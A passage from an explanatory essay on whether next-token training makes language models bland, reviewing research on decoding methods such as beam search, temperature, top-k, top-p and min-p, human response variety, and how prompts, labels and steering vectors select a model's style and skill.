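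Li and colleagues' results point at least as much to the search as to the training objective, which they blamed on the grounds that a network trained for likelihood gives safe replies a high probability. On Twitter conversations, they also tried greedy decoding, which often misses the most likely reply because it commits to one word at a time, and it gave more varied replies than the thorough search. They mention random sampling only in a footnote, and dismiss it because they would rather have a proper objective than "cope with an inadequate one and add noise to it". I think this complaint is mistaken, because log loss fits the whole distribution of replies rather than teaching a network to find one best reply, and sampling reproduces that distribution.

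Their remedy was to penalise replies that are probable whatever the message is. If S is the message and T is a possible reply, they choose the T with the highest value of

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T) is the probability of the reply when the message is unknown, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 1, the score is the logarithm of p(T | S) / p(T), a measure of mutual information. The ratio is how many times likelier the message makes the reply. If "Not much" has a probability of 2 percent both after the question about the weekend and after messages in general, its ratio is 1 and its score is 0. If the reply about the library book has a probability of 0.1 percent after the question and 0.001 percent in general, its ratio is 100 and its score is 4.6, so it scores higher than "Not much" even though it is twenty times less probable after the question.

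Bayes' theorem turns the formula into another one that ranks replies in the same order:

(1 − λ) log p(T | S) + λ log p(S | T)

The new term, p(S | T), measures how well the reply predicts the message. "I don't know" gives almost no clue to the question that came before it.

Subtracting log p(T) penalises fluent text along with dull text, which led the network to produce ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words. The Bayes version needs a finished reply to compute p(S | T), so they used it to re-rank the candidates from beam search.

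On the film data, the subtraction method produced nearly five times as many distinct word pairs, relative to the length of the output. The reply to "How much time do you have here?" changed from "I don't know." to "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." On the Twitter data, re-ranking raised the same measure from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges also preferred the re-ranked replies to the ordinary ones, but this result is less impressive because Li and colleagues had told them to favour specific replies.

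Despite the paper's title, Li and colleagues kept ordinary likelihood as the training objective and used the new formulas only to choose the output. The specific replies must therefore already have had a reasonable probability in the trained model, but the old selection method had not chosen them. Re-ranking helped less on the film data because beam search had found mostly dull candidates. The subtitles also don't show who is speaking, so many of the "replies" in training weren't replies, which probably favoured lines that fit anywhere.

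### Sampling from a better model

By 2020, a Google chatbot called Meena had mostly avoided the problem without a special formula. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues trained it purely on next-token prediction, using 40 billion words of social media conversation (*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, 2020). It had 2.6 billion parameters, large for a chatbot at the time.

Meena's developers asked one version of the network "Why do you like the ocean?" The ten best replies from beam search were three versions of "Why don't you like the ocean?" and seven of "I don't like the ocean, I love it". Ten sampled replies included one about moving to Hawaii and planning to study marine biology, one about being born in the desert, and one about liking the various types of fish. The model had scored all of these much lower than the replies from beam search. In ordinary use, Meena sampled 20 replies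 and sent the most probable one, so it still somewhat favoured likely replies.

Adiwardana and colleagues also asked people whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Replying "That's nice" to "I love tennis" makes sense but isn't specific, because the reply would fit dozens of other conversations. To show why they needed both questions, they built a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges rated 70 percent of its replies as sensible and none as specific.

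"Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot" compared versions of the chatbot Meena with different designs and training settings. The versions with lower perplexity gave more specific replies, and differences in perplexity accounted for 94 percent of the variation in specificity. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, so lower perplexity means better next-token prediction. This result is the opposite of what we would expect if next-token prediction pushed models towards bland replies. Part of the gain in specificity came from better models making more sense, since a reply that made no sense was automatically counted as not specific.

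The developers had also removed every message that appeared more than 100 times in the data, which must have removed many stock replies. That may be one reason Meena was less dull than the film network, but it can't explain the differences between versions of Meena, which all learned from the same data. In about a third of conversations, Meena also began repeating its own earlier replies, in one case saying five times that it would "love to go to Japan". The developers later added a rule to stop this.

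Both systems are outdated, and today's assistants receive far more training, of several kinds. The older systems are still useful examples because in each, the same network produced dull or specific output depending on how a program chose that output.

### How much people differ

People are often dull too. In the Meena study, judges rated only 69 to 75 percent of human replies as specific.

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, measured how much people's writing differs on the same task by comparing the words, grammatical patterns and meaning of pairs of texts. People differed least when they translated or simplified a sentence, because the content was fixed. Stories from the same Reddit prompt shared much of their basic grammar but differed a lot in content. Replies in a conversation differed most on all three measures. This result is probably exaggerated, because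 some people wrote up to three replies to the same conversation and were told to avoid short generic ones.

The researchers also sampled from models trained for each task. The story model, GPT-2, and the dialogue model, its relative DialoGPT, varied somewhat more than people did. The translation and simplification models varied less than people did. Ten human translators put "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, while ten samples from the translation model all used the same phrase.

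More variety did not mean better writing. In one conversation, a speaker has to take a business call, and all the people replied with something like "Sure! Go ahead." One of DialoGPT's replies was "You don't need a business call. You need a friend." The human replies are more generic, but they are also the right replies.

For single words, the best evidence comes from the Provo Corpus, a set of 55 short passages in which people guessed the next word at every position. *Language models outperform cloze predictability in a cognitive model of reading* notes that strongly constrained contexts, like the baby's sour face, are rare in natural reading. Ilia and Aziz split the answers at each position, about 40 on average, into two groups and compared them by total variation distance. This distance is 0 when each word makes up the same share of both groups and 1 when the groups have no words in common.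 The average was 0.42, so about 42 percent of one group's answers would have to change to match the other's. Part of this difference is due to chance, since each group had only about 20 answers.

The distance between GPT-2 and people was 0.64, and GPT-2 did worst where people disagreed most with one another. ChatGPT, which had been post-trained, was further away at 0.76. Asking it to list 40 options at once increased the distance to 0.82.

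Ilia and Aziz suspected that models do badly because their training data rarely contains two continuations of the same passage. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested this by fine-tuning models on all the human answers at each position. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model, the distance fell from 0.81 to 0.50, not far from the human figure of 0.44 in the same test. GPT-2 improved less, from 0.61 to 0.55. Fine-tuning on the original passages, which have only one continuation at each position, made almost no difference. Both cases used cross-entropy loss, so the improvement came from the data. Fine-tuning on all the human answers also made Mistral worse at factual questions with only one right answer.

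### Many texts, few ideas

Completion studies are least informative about the most inventive answers. If one writer in a thousand would continue a sentence brilliantly, a study with 100 participants will probably miss it. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) points out that the completion task elicits a single response, while a model's predictions draw on billions of training examples. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) found that people and models agree less about low-probability words, and suggests that this is partly because there are too few human answers.

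A prompt can also have an enormous number of acceptable continuations while the inventive ones have hardly any probability. In the weekend example, all 980 specific replies could be about cleaning the flat, and the library book could have a probability of one in a billion. Nearly every sample would then be a different sentence expressing the same idea. Similarly, two runs of 100 tosses of the coin are practically never identical, but almost all runs have about 60 heads.

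*Echoes in AI* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4, which wrote 100 continuations of the first part of Franz Kafka's short story "Give It Up". A single continuation might seem novel, but the same plot elements and particular words, including "bakery", recurred across the set. GPT-4 had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the base model would have repeated itself as much.

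## How the output method favours or avoids the most probable text

The argument's second link is the claim that a model outputs the most probable continuation. Whether it does depends on the decoding method, which developers can change without retraining the model. Some methods search for the most probable text, and others avoid it.

### The main decoding methods

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable passage. After "Time is a", it always picks "river" (60 percent) over "thief" (25 percent). Suppose the most probable token after "river" has a probability of 30 percent, while a full stop after "thief" has 90 percent. The "river" version then has a probability of 18 percent (0.60 × 0.30), and "Time is a thief." has 22.5 percent (0.25 × 0.90). Beam search with two candidates keeps both words after the first step, so it finds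 the second version. A wider beam usually finds more probable text, but it can still miss the most probable passage by dropping its beginning too early.

Plain sampling leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it picks "river" 60 percent of the time.

Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

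q_T(x) = q(x)^(1/T) / Σ q(y)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and as it rises, all tokens approach the same probability. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and divides it by the sum of the squares, so 60, 25 and 15 percent become about 81, 14 and 5 percent.

This blandness comes from the low sampling temperature, not from training. The model still gives "river" a probability of 60 percent, and learning the narrower probabilities would have raised its training loss by about 0.13 nats. The effect builds up over a text. If a passage contains 20 choices like this one, plain sampling picks the most probable word every time in about one attempt in 27,000, while sampling at temperature 0.5 does so in about one in 69. Rare words lose the largest share of their probability. "Landlord"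 drops from one in ten thousand to about one in 40 million.

Three other methods, known as truncation, give some tokens a probability of zero and rescale the rest:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed it because a fixed k keeps too few tokens where many words would fit and too many where only one would.
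- Min-p keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. It comes from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*.

| Method | "river" | "thief" | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain sampling | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 60% | 25% | 15% |
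| Min-p, fraction 0.3 | 71% | 29% | 0% |

Min-p drops every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's, so the threshold falls when the top word is less probable. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model completes a sentence saying that rainbows come from the dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent, which a temperature of 3 lowers to 34.4 percent. With a fraction of 0.1, min-p then drops every word below 3.44 percent, which leaves only "light" and "sunlight". After "The battle that ensued", the top word has a probability of 11.9 percent at the same temperature, so the threshold is 1.19 percent and many more words remain.

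### What the most probable text looks like

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web pages it hadn't trained on. They generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens and counted how many ended in a loop, with a phrase occurring at least three times at the end. They also measured each text's perplexity under GPT-2, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model.

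| Text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Greedy decoding got stuck repeating itself nearly three times out of four. In one example, beam search continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes by repeating the name of a Mexican university until the text ended. Such loops are hard to escape because GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. In human writing, probability varies much more from word to word and rarely stays high for several words in a row.

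Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to people's habit of not stating the obvious. They conjecture that models trained to predict one word at a time can't capture this habit and are "forced to favor the lowest common denominator". Their own measurements count against that conjecture. GPT-2 learned from text that already reflects the habit, and its plain samples were less predictable than human writing. The bland text appeared when the decoding method searched for high-probability output.

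Beam search only approximates the most probable text. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found an English-to-German model's most probable translation for each of the 2,169 sentences in a standard test. This exact search was possible because their program could abandon any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far, since adding a word can only lower a translation's probability.

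The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 percent of the sentences. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search was usable because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of the sentences.

A text's probability shrinks as it gets longer, so an empty translation with a probability of one in 10,000 is more probable than a sensible one with twenty tokens at 60 percent each (about one in 27,000). For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the empty translation was nearly always the most probable. Length caused most of the problem, though. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne limited the search to translations as long as the human one, and exact search then scored slightly higher than beam search (37.9 against 37.0). The most probable text can therefore be good when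 the task fixes both its content and its length.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how quality changes between these extremes. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 passages with very different probabilities under a language model. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. For example, one continuation of an article about the Atlanta Falcons football team had a log-probability of −74 and was an ordinary sentence about the players, while another, at −14, repeated the article's opening. They call this drop in quality at high probabilities the likelihood trap. Passages beyond the peak held less than 0.5 percent of the total probability, so plain sampling hardly ever produces them.

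Zhang and colleagues also compared decoding methods at equal levels of diversity, using over 38,000 paired ratings of GPT-2's continuations of 48 text openings. Plain sampling produced the most varied text, but also the lowest in quality. Quality rose as the methods concentrated on likelier tokens, so developers have a good reason to accept some loss of variety. At high diversity, the methods scored about the same. At low diversity, top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature. The researchers had hoped to do better by favouring whole passages with a high probability and rejecting those beyond the probability at which quality peaks, but this did worse than the other methods.

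One explanation for the trap is that very probable text carries little information. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that text seems human when its information content is close to the average for the language. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to each word. The method computes the entropy, or average surprise, of the next-token distribution and ranks tokens by how close their surprise is to that average. It selects tokens, closest first, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, then samples from them.

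This method can exclude the most probable token. In the weekend example, "Not much" had a probability of 2 percent and each of 980 specific replies had 0.1 percent. If every reply were a single token, the entropy would be 6.85 nats. Each specific reply has a surprise of 6.91 nats, close to the entropy, while "Not much" has a surprise of only 3.91 nats. With a total of 0.95, the method would therefore never produce "Not much".

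Meister and colleagues tested typical sampling by fine-tuning GPT-2 on stories and having people rate its output. Typical sampling reduced repetition compared with some settings of top-k and top-p, but all the methods received similar average ratings, between 4.09 and 4.15, and human stories received 4.12. Plain sampling received 4.13, so it doesn't always do as badly as it did in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

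### Why developers cut off rare tokens

A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them make no sense at any given point. Suppose that at each step, 10,000 nonsensical tokens together have a 1 percent probability. A passage of 100 tokens would avoid all of them only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), even though each one is extremely unlikely. One bad token also makes others more likely, because it becomes part of the text the model continues. For example, when Holtzman and colleagues sampled the unicorn story from all the tokens, the animals became Bolivian cattle who say "Lunch, marge."

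Truncation removes low-probability tokens. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero. If a model never overestimates a token's probability by more than a certain amount, any token it assigns a probability above that amount must be possible in real text. The guarantee doesn't cover tokens below the threshold, many of which are also good.

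This is the basis of Klinge and colleagues' point that top-k sampling can make innovative wording impossible. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence. The researchers had the model Qwen3.5-35B begin a story with "In", forced it to continue with tokens from across its probability ranking, and completed each story greedily. A compressed version of the same model judged the results; it agreed with human raters about 81 percent of the time.

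The top-ranked token was "2045", which led to a story about the last library. "Obsidian" ranked 201st, "Eco-Station" 10,002nd and "cartoons" 42,273rd, and all three led to stories that received full marks. But the token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story". A top-k limit of 40 would exclude all the good openings except "2045", while a limit high enough to include "cartoons" would also allow many bad ones.

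Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that such losses multiply. For example, if a cutoff keeps 90 percent of the good continuations at each of 50 choices, only about 0.5 percent of the good texts remain reachable (0.9⁵⁰). They also sampled the first two tokens only from those the judge had accepted, regardless of rank. This produced more varied meanings than any cutoff, with a diversity score of 0.40 against 0.33 for top-k, although the scores varied widely.

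So Klinge and colleagues are right that truncation can rule out good, unusual words. But this is a fault of the decoding method. Turning truncation off wouldn't help much with a word like "cartoons", because plain sampling would hardly ever pick it either. Unusual writing can also come from likely tokens. In the story that began with "Obsidian", a baker sells "loaves of warm silence". The researchers forced only the opening, so every word of that phrase was the model's most probable choice.

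### What temperature can and cannot do

Chatbots don't run at a temperature of zero, so they don't always output the most probable text. This is a popular reply to the whole argument, and it refutes the strict version of the second link. It doesn't show that the output is varied, because samples from a narrow distribution are similar to each other.

Raising the temperature can't fully repair such a distribution. For the model that gives "river" 98 percent and the other two endings 1 percent each, a temperature of about 4.2 brings "river" back down to 60 percent, but the other two get 20 percent each instead of 25 and 15. Temperature can't separate two tokens that the model gives equal probability, or correct the order of tokens that it ranks wrongly.

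Nonsensical tokens would have most of the probability long before the temperature reached 4.2, because each gains a little and there are thousands of them. If "river", "thief" and the other good endings have 60, 25 and 14 percent at a temperature of 1, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 1 percent, the nonsensical tokens' share rises to 8 percent at a temperature of 1.2, 42 percent at 1.5 and 86 percent at 2.

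In most experiments with real models, temperature changes word choice more than anything else. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares English and Czech texts generated at temperatures of 0 and 1. Vocabulary was at least as varied at 1 as at 0 for every model except DeepSeek in Czech. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that temperature had no systematic effect on style in either language it covers. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) found that higher temperatures made stories slightly more novel and, more noticeably, less coherent.

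Raising the temperature usually has a small effect on the variety of ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 GPT-4o ideas at each setting into categories. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and the number of distinct combinations from 89 to 97. The same number of human ideas covered 28 categories and 209 combinations. At 2.0, GPT-4o's output was often too garbled to sort.

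*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from raising the temperature, again with GPT-4o. The diversity of GPT-4o's product ideas rose from 0.618 at a temperature of 0 to 0.679 at 1. The two results are compatible, because going from 0 to 1 restores the model's own distribution, while going above 1 distorts it. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) studies several interacting models and finds that meanings within a run usually varied most at intermediate temperatures. At a temperature of 2, different runs resembled one another more than expected for some models.

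Banayeeanzade and colleagues' story openings show that a story can start with one unlikely token and still use familiar ideas. The stories that began with "Eco-Station" and "cartoons" both had a character called Elara. "Eco-Station" also led to a "single, glowing" fern, and an opening about Darth Vader's castle led to a single, glowing flower. Greedy completion probably made this repetition worse.

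Banayeeanzade and colleagues also asked models for random digits and random US states, where every valid answer should be equally likely. The models heavily favoured a few answers, and raising the temperature moved a lot of probability to invalid answers before it made the valid ones equally likely. This is a fair test of whether a model can follow the instruction, but a weaker test of the training objective, because log loss rewards matching the frequencies in the training text, and people don't mention all states equally often. They don't establish which stage of training causes the problem.

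*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) tested whether changing the temperature can restore variety that a trained model lacks. It measured precision, the share of a model's output that resembles the reference text, and recall, the share of the reference text's range that the output covers. Random gibberish is diverse but does not increase recall. On stories and programming problems, lowering the temperature nearly always raised precision and reduced recall. Raising the temperature increased recall slightly or not at all, and raising it further reduced recall.

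Changing the training loss worked better. Verine and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Olmo-1B on stories with ordinary log loss and measured 81.4 percent precision and 8.9 percent recall. One of their alternative losses raised recall to 12.6 percent with almost no change in precision. With Llama 3.2 3B, recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0 percent, but precision fell from 77.4 to 59.9 percent. Training was also less stable with the new losses.

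This partly supports the argument, since a model trained with log loss lacked variety that a different loss recovered. But an earlier loss called GOLD, which gives extra weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability, is much closer to what the argument describes. Olmo-1B trained with GOLD had 99.3 percent precision and 0.2 percent recall, and produced far less variety than it did with ordinary log loss.

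Min-p was meant to make high temperatures usable. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on school mathematics problems with Mistral 7B. At a temperature of 1.5, the model solved none of the problems with plain sampling and 18.4 percent with min-p. Nguyen and colleagues also had people rate stories from Llama 3 70B, and reported that min-p scored higher than top-p on both quality and diversity.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and disagreed. The original paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues made 12 comparisons of min-p with plain sampling and top-p, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures. After correction for the number of tests, min-p was significantly better in only one, for quality at a temperature of 3. They also gave every method the same number of settings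 to try on the mathematics problems, and min-p was no better than the others on most models.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with new raters and settings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p beat its rivals only where every method scored lower than it would have at a gentler setting. Min-p seems to limit the damage from a high temperature, but there is little evidence that it produces better or more varied text than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. In the first study, people rated the diversity of min-p's stories at 7.74 out of 10 at a temperature of 1, 7.96 at 2 and 7.66 at 3, so tripling the temperature made no noticeable difference to readers.

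Other ways of adding variety have done better. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a pool of ideas drawn equally from four companies' models was almost as diverse as human ideas. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models reason in different languages before answering. Higher temperatures also added diversity in these experiments, but mixing languages at a temperature of 1 produced about as much diversity as using only English at 2.

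## How the prompt selects a style

Every decoding method starts from the model's probabilities, which depend on the preceding text. Researchers call this dependence conditioning. With the same training and temperature, a model may continue "Time is a" with "river" after the first lines of a greeting card and with "dimension" after a page of a physics textbook.

### A mixture of styles

Training text comes from a great many writers, and a document mostly keeps the style it begins in. The probability of a text after a prompt is therefore a sum over styles, written s:

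p(text | prompt) = Σ p(s | prompt) × p(text | prompt, s)

The first factor is the probability that a document beginning with this prompt is in style s. The second is the probability of the text if the document is in that style. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes next-token prediction in this form, with style as one example of a hidden variable. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same form, with a "concept" in place of a style, to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

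Training on log loss pushes a network to predict as if it were adding up a list of styles, though no model contains such a list. A model that can't tell greeting cards from physics textbooks has to split its probability between "river" and "dimension". An even split adds 0.69 nats to the loss each time, which a model that can tell them apart avoids. The same applies to writing quality. A page with three spelling mistakes will probably be followed by more mistakes, so a model that predicted only correct spelling would do badly on the next page.

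*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a small test of this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its articles came from authors who believe one set of statements, a third from authors who believe a different set, and a third from authors who believe both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a network on 10,000 of these articles with no author information. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third, close to the proportions in the training text. If the network had learned a blend, every article would have mixed the two sets. By about the fifth statement of an article, a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy.

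Andreas also describes an experiment with real text. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether film reviews were favourable with 92 percent accuracy. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

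### Why a sample can outweigh a label

Suppose that prize-winning fiction makes up 5 percent of the stories in the training text, and that a certain cue, such as a line naming a literary prize, is 20 times likelier to come before such fiction than before other stories. (These figures are invented.) Bayes' rule gives the effect of the cue, and in terms of odds it is a multiplication:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × p(cue | prize-winning) / p(cue | other)

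The odds of prize-winning fiction start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The cue raises them to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51 percent. If the prompt continues with an opening sentence that is 50 times more likely in prize-winning fiction, the odds become 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98 percent.

At 51 percent, about half of the model's stories are in the prize-winning style and the rest are ordinary, rather than all of them falling somewhere in between. The model samples the second sentence of a story conditioned on the first, so a story that starts well will probably continue well.

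A writing sample can outweigh a label because every word of the sample adds evidence about the style. Suppose each word of a 100-word paragraph is 5 percent likelier in prize-winning fiction than elsewhere, given the words before it. The paragraph as a whole is then about 130 times likelier (1.05¹⁰⁰), which raises the probability of prize-winning fiction from 5 percent to 87 percent without any label. If a clumsy paragraph is 130 times likelier in ordinary fiction, adding it after the prize label lowers the probability from 51 percent to less than 1 percent.

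The factor of 20 also comes from the training text, not from the meaning of the words. If amateurs put "award-winning" above their stories as often as magazines do, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 5 percent. Few brilliant stories have the word "brilliant" printed above them, so asking a base model for a brilliant story may barely raise the probability of getting one.

Xie and colleagues prove something similar for prompts that consist of separate examples. As examples accumulate, each wrong concept loses weight exponentially relative to the right one, if the concepts are different enough. Longer examples also help. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that this distribution includes the right concept. It also accounts for the prompt's unusual format, since real documents rarely consist of unrelated examples in a row.

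### Early tests with GPT-3

People could try such cues on fiction with GPT-3, a large base model that OpenAI released in 2020. In a post called *GPT-3*, Arram Sabeti kept the same invented title, "They Come From The Earth", and invented author, John Vickersonik, and changed only the line above them. The line described the piece as "an award winning short story" in one version and "a short story" in another, and in a third it read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". Sabeti expected a fourth version to give the worst stories.

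Sabeti published the first five stories for each introduction and judged that their quality followed the expected order. In one "award winning" story, a crowd watches a ship arrive "like pilgrims at an altar". A "plz enjoy" story begins, "The story of they come from the earth, is a true one." In a story from the last group, children find cockroaches in the dirt and their parents immediately call scientists.

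This is weak evidence, because there were only five stories per introduction and the only judge, Sabeti, knew which introduction had produced each one. The groups also overlap. One "award winning" story is a stiff scene about three monsters in a van's headlamps, while the last group includes a fairly lively story about a hunter with a can of beans that fell off a delivery truck. The mixture formula predicts some overlap, since a cue changes how often each style appears and doesn't improve every story by the same amount. Instead of a story, four other attempts produced things like a summary or a copyright notice, which also appear below titles and authors' names.

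Another early user of GPT-3 had the same trouble with literary parodies. The model would start one, then drift into one-line reviews of famous novels or fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. Writing the first two or three sentences of the parody in the prompt fixed this. The user also advised keeping typos out of prompts, because GPT-3 would continue careless text with more careless text. These are anecdotes, and many of the best samples from that period were picked from several attempts. Sabeti's stories are more useful in this respect because they were not picked that way.

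There is better data on how prompts affect truthfulness. Andreas reports an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans with questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, the model answered about 38 percent of them truthfully, and larger models did worse than small ones, as one would expect if they reproduced the most common answer. The figure rose to 58 percent with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20 percent with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained the answers. Even with the professor prompt, the model was wrong 42 percent of the time, so a good cue can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

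### Skill in a chess model

Chess allows a cleaner test because it has an objective measure of quality. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small networks, the larger with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in the records of 16 million games from the website Lichess. The networks were not given the rules or any information about the players.

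Predicting a weak chess player's next move means predicting mistakes, so knowing the player's skill helps. Karvonen tested whether a simple classifier could use a network's internal state to predict whether White's Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) was below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time for the larger network, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network of the same design.

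Karvonen then used this to change how well the networks played. Subtracting the average internal state in 2,000 weak games from the average in 2,000 strong games gives a list of numbers, a "skill vector", which a program can add to the network's internal state or subtract from it as it plays. The opponent was the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo. Each figure is the win rate over 5,000 games:

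| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The games that began with random moves are the closest thing here to a badly written prompt. In these games, the larger network's win rate fell from 69.6 to 16.7 percent, although the network and decoding were unchanged. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the loss, so the network could play these positions much better than it did, and their unfamiliarity might explain only part of the drop. Karvonen suggests that the network treated the random moves as weak play and predicted more of it. The classifier labelled 99.4 percent of these games as low-skill, which supports this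 explanation.

From a normal start, the vector helped only a little. Steering can keep a model from playing below its ability, but these networks probably had little unused skill to bring out. The average rating in their training games was 1690, which Karvonen thinks is already more than they can manage.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a later chess model, Allie, whose developers put both players' ratings in front of every game in training, so the model doesn't have to infer them. They used one learned list of numbers for a weak player at 500 Elo and another for a strong player at 3000, and mixed the two for ratings in between rather than giving each rating its own token. A rating of 2000, for example, is 40 percent weak and 60 percent strong. A user sets Allie's playing strength by changing the rating.

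### Labels in the training text

Allie follows CTRL, a 2019 language model whose developers put control codes in front of the training text. A control code is a label for the kind of text that follows, and a user can put the same code in a prompt to ask for that kind. In terms of Bayes' rule, training with labels makes the label a reliable sign of the style.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used website names, a label that most web text already has. For the first 90 percent of pretraining, every document began with a name such as en.wikipedia.org. They left the labels out of the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters reached the same average score on ten tests as one trained without labels on 50 percent more text.

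The labels could also steer the model. Without a label or any example questions, it answered 54.7 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly. Putting the name of the trivia site factmonster.com in front raised the score to 60.9 percent, while the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6 percent. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, site names invented to suit each test raised the average score by only 0.5 points, probably because the examples already made it clear what kind of text to expect. The same names made a difference of only 0.1 points for an ordinary model. That fits the account above, since an ordinary model's training text rarely has the site's name in front of it. But starting with Wikipedia's address made the output of both models less toxic, so ordinary pretraining teaches some labels as well.

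*Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels, such as web addresses and fine-grained quality scores, speed up pretraining, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. But in experiments with artificial languages reported in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), training with labels made models worse at working out the hidden source from a short piece of text. When the label always supplies the source, training does less to teach the network to infer it.

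In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Abram Demski proposes labelling training text with its author, date and type where these are known. A user could then ask for a news article from a given year and have a better idea of what the model was extrapolating from. Demski would also train the model to predict the labels from the text. If it writes a page in somebody's style but doesn't name that person when asked who wrote the page, it has failed to use something it learned about the style, and training can correct that.

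One risk of the proposal is that adding any author's name could make the output academic if most of the texts with an author label are academic papers. The training would have to prevent the presence of a label from affecting style by itself.

Demski hasn't tested the proposal, but gives an example of the problem it should solve. Demski's brother uploaded some of his emails to Claude's style feature, which summarised them in terms such as "clear, concise, professional language". The emails Claude then wrote sounded like Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*. The summary may well have been accurate, but it contained far less information than the original emails, and it fits millions of people, so it could do little to identify one person's style.

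### Imitating particular writers

Several studies have tested whether recent assistants can continue in a writer's style after seeing several pages of that writer's work. Mostly the assistants don't do this very well, although they should be able to if samples are such strong evidence.

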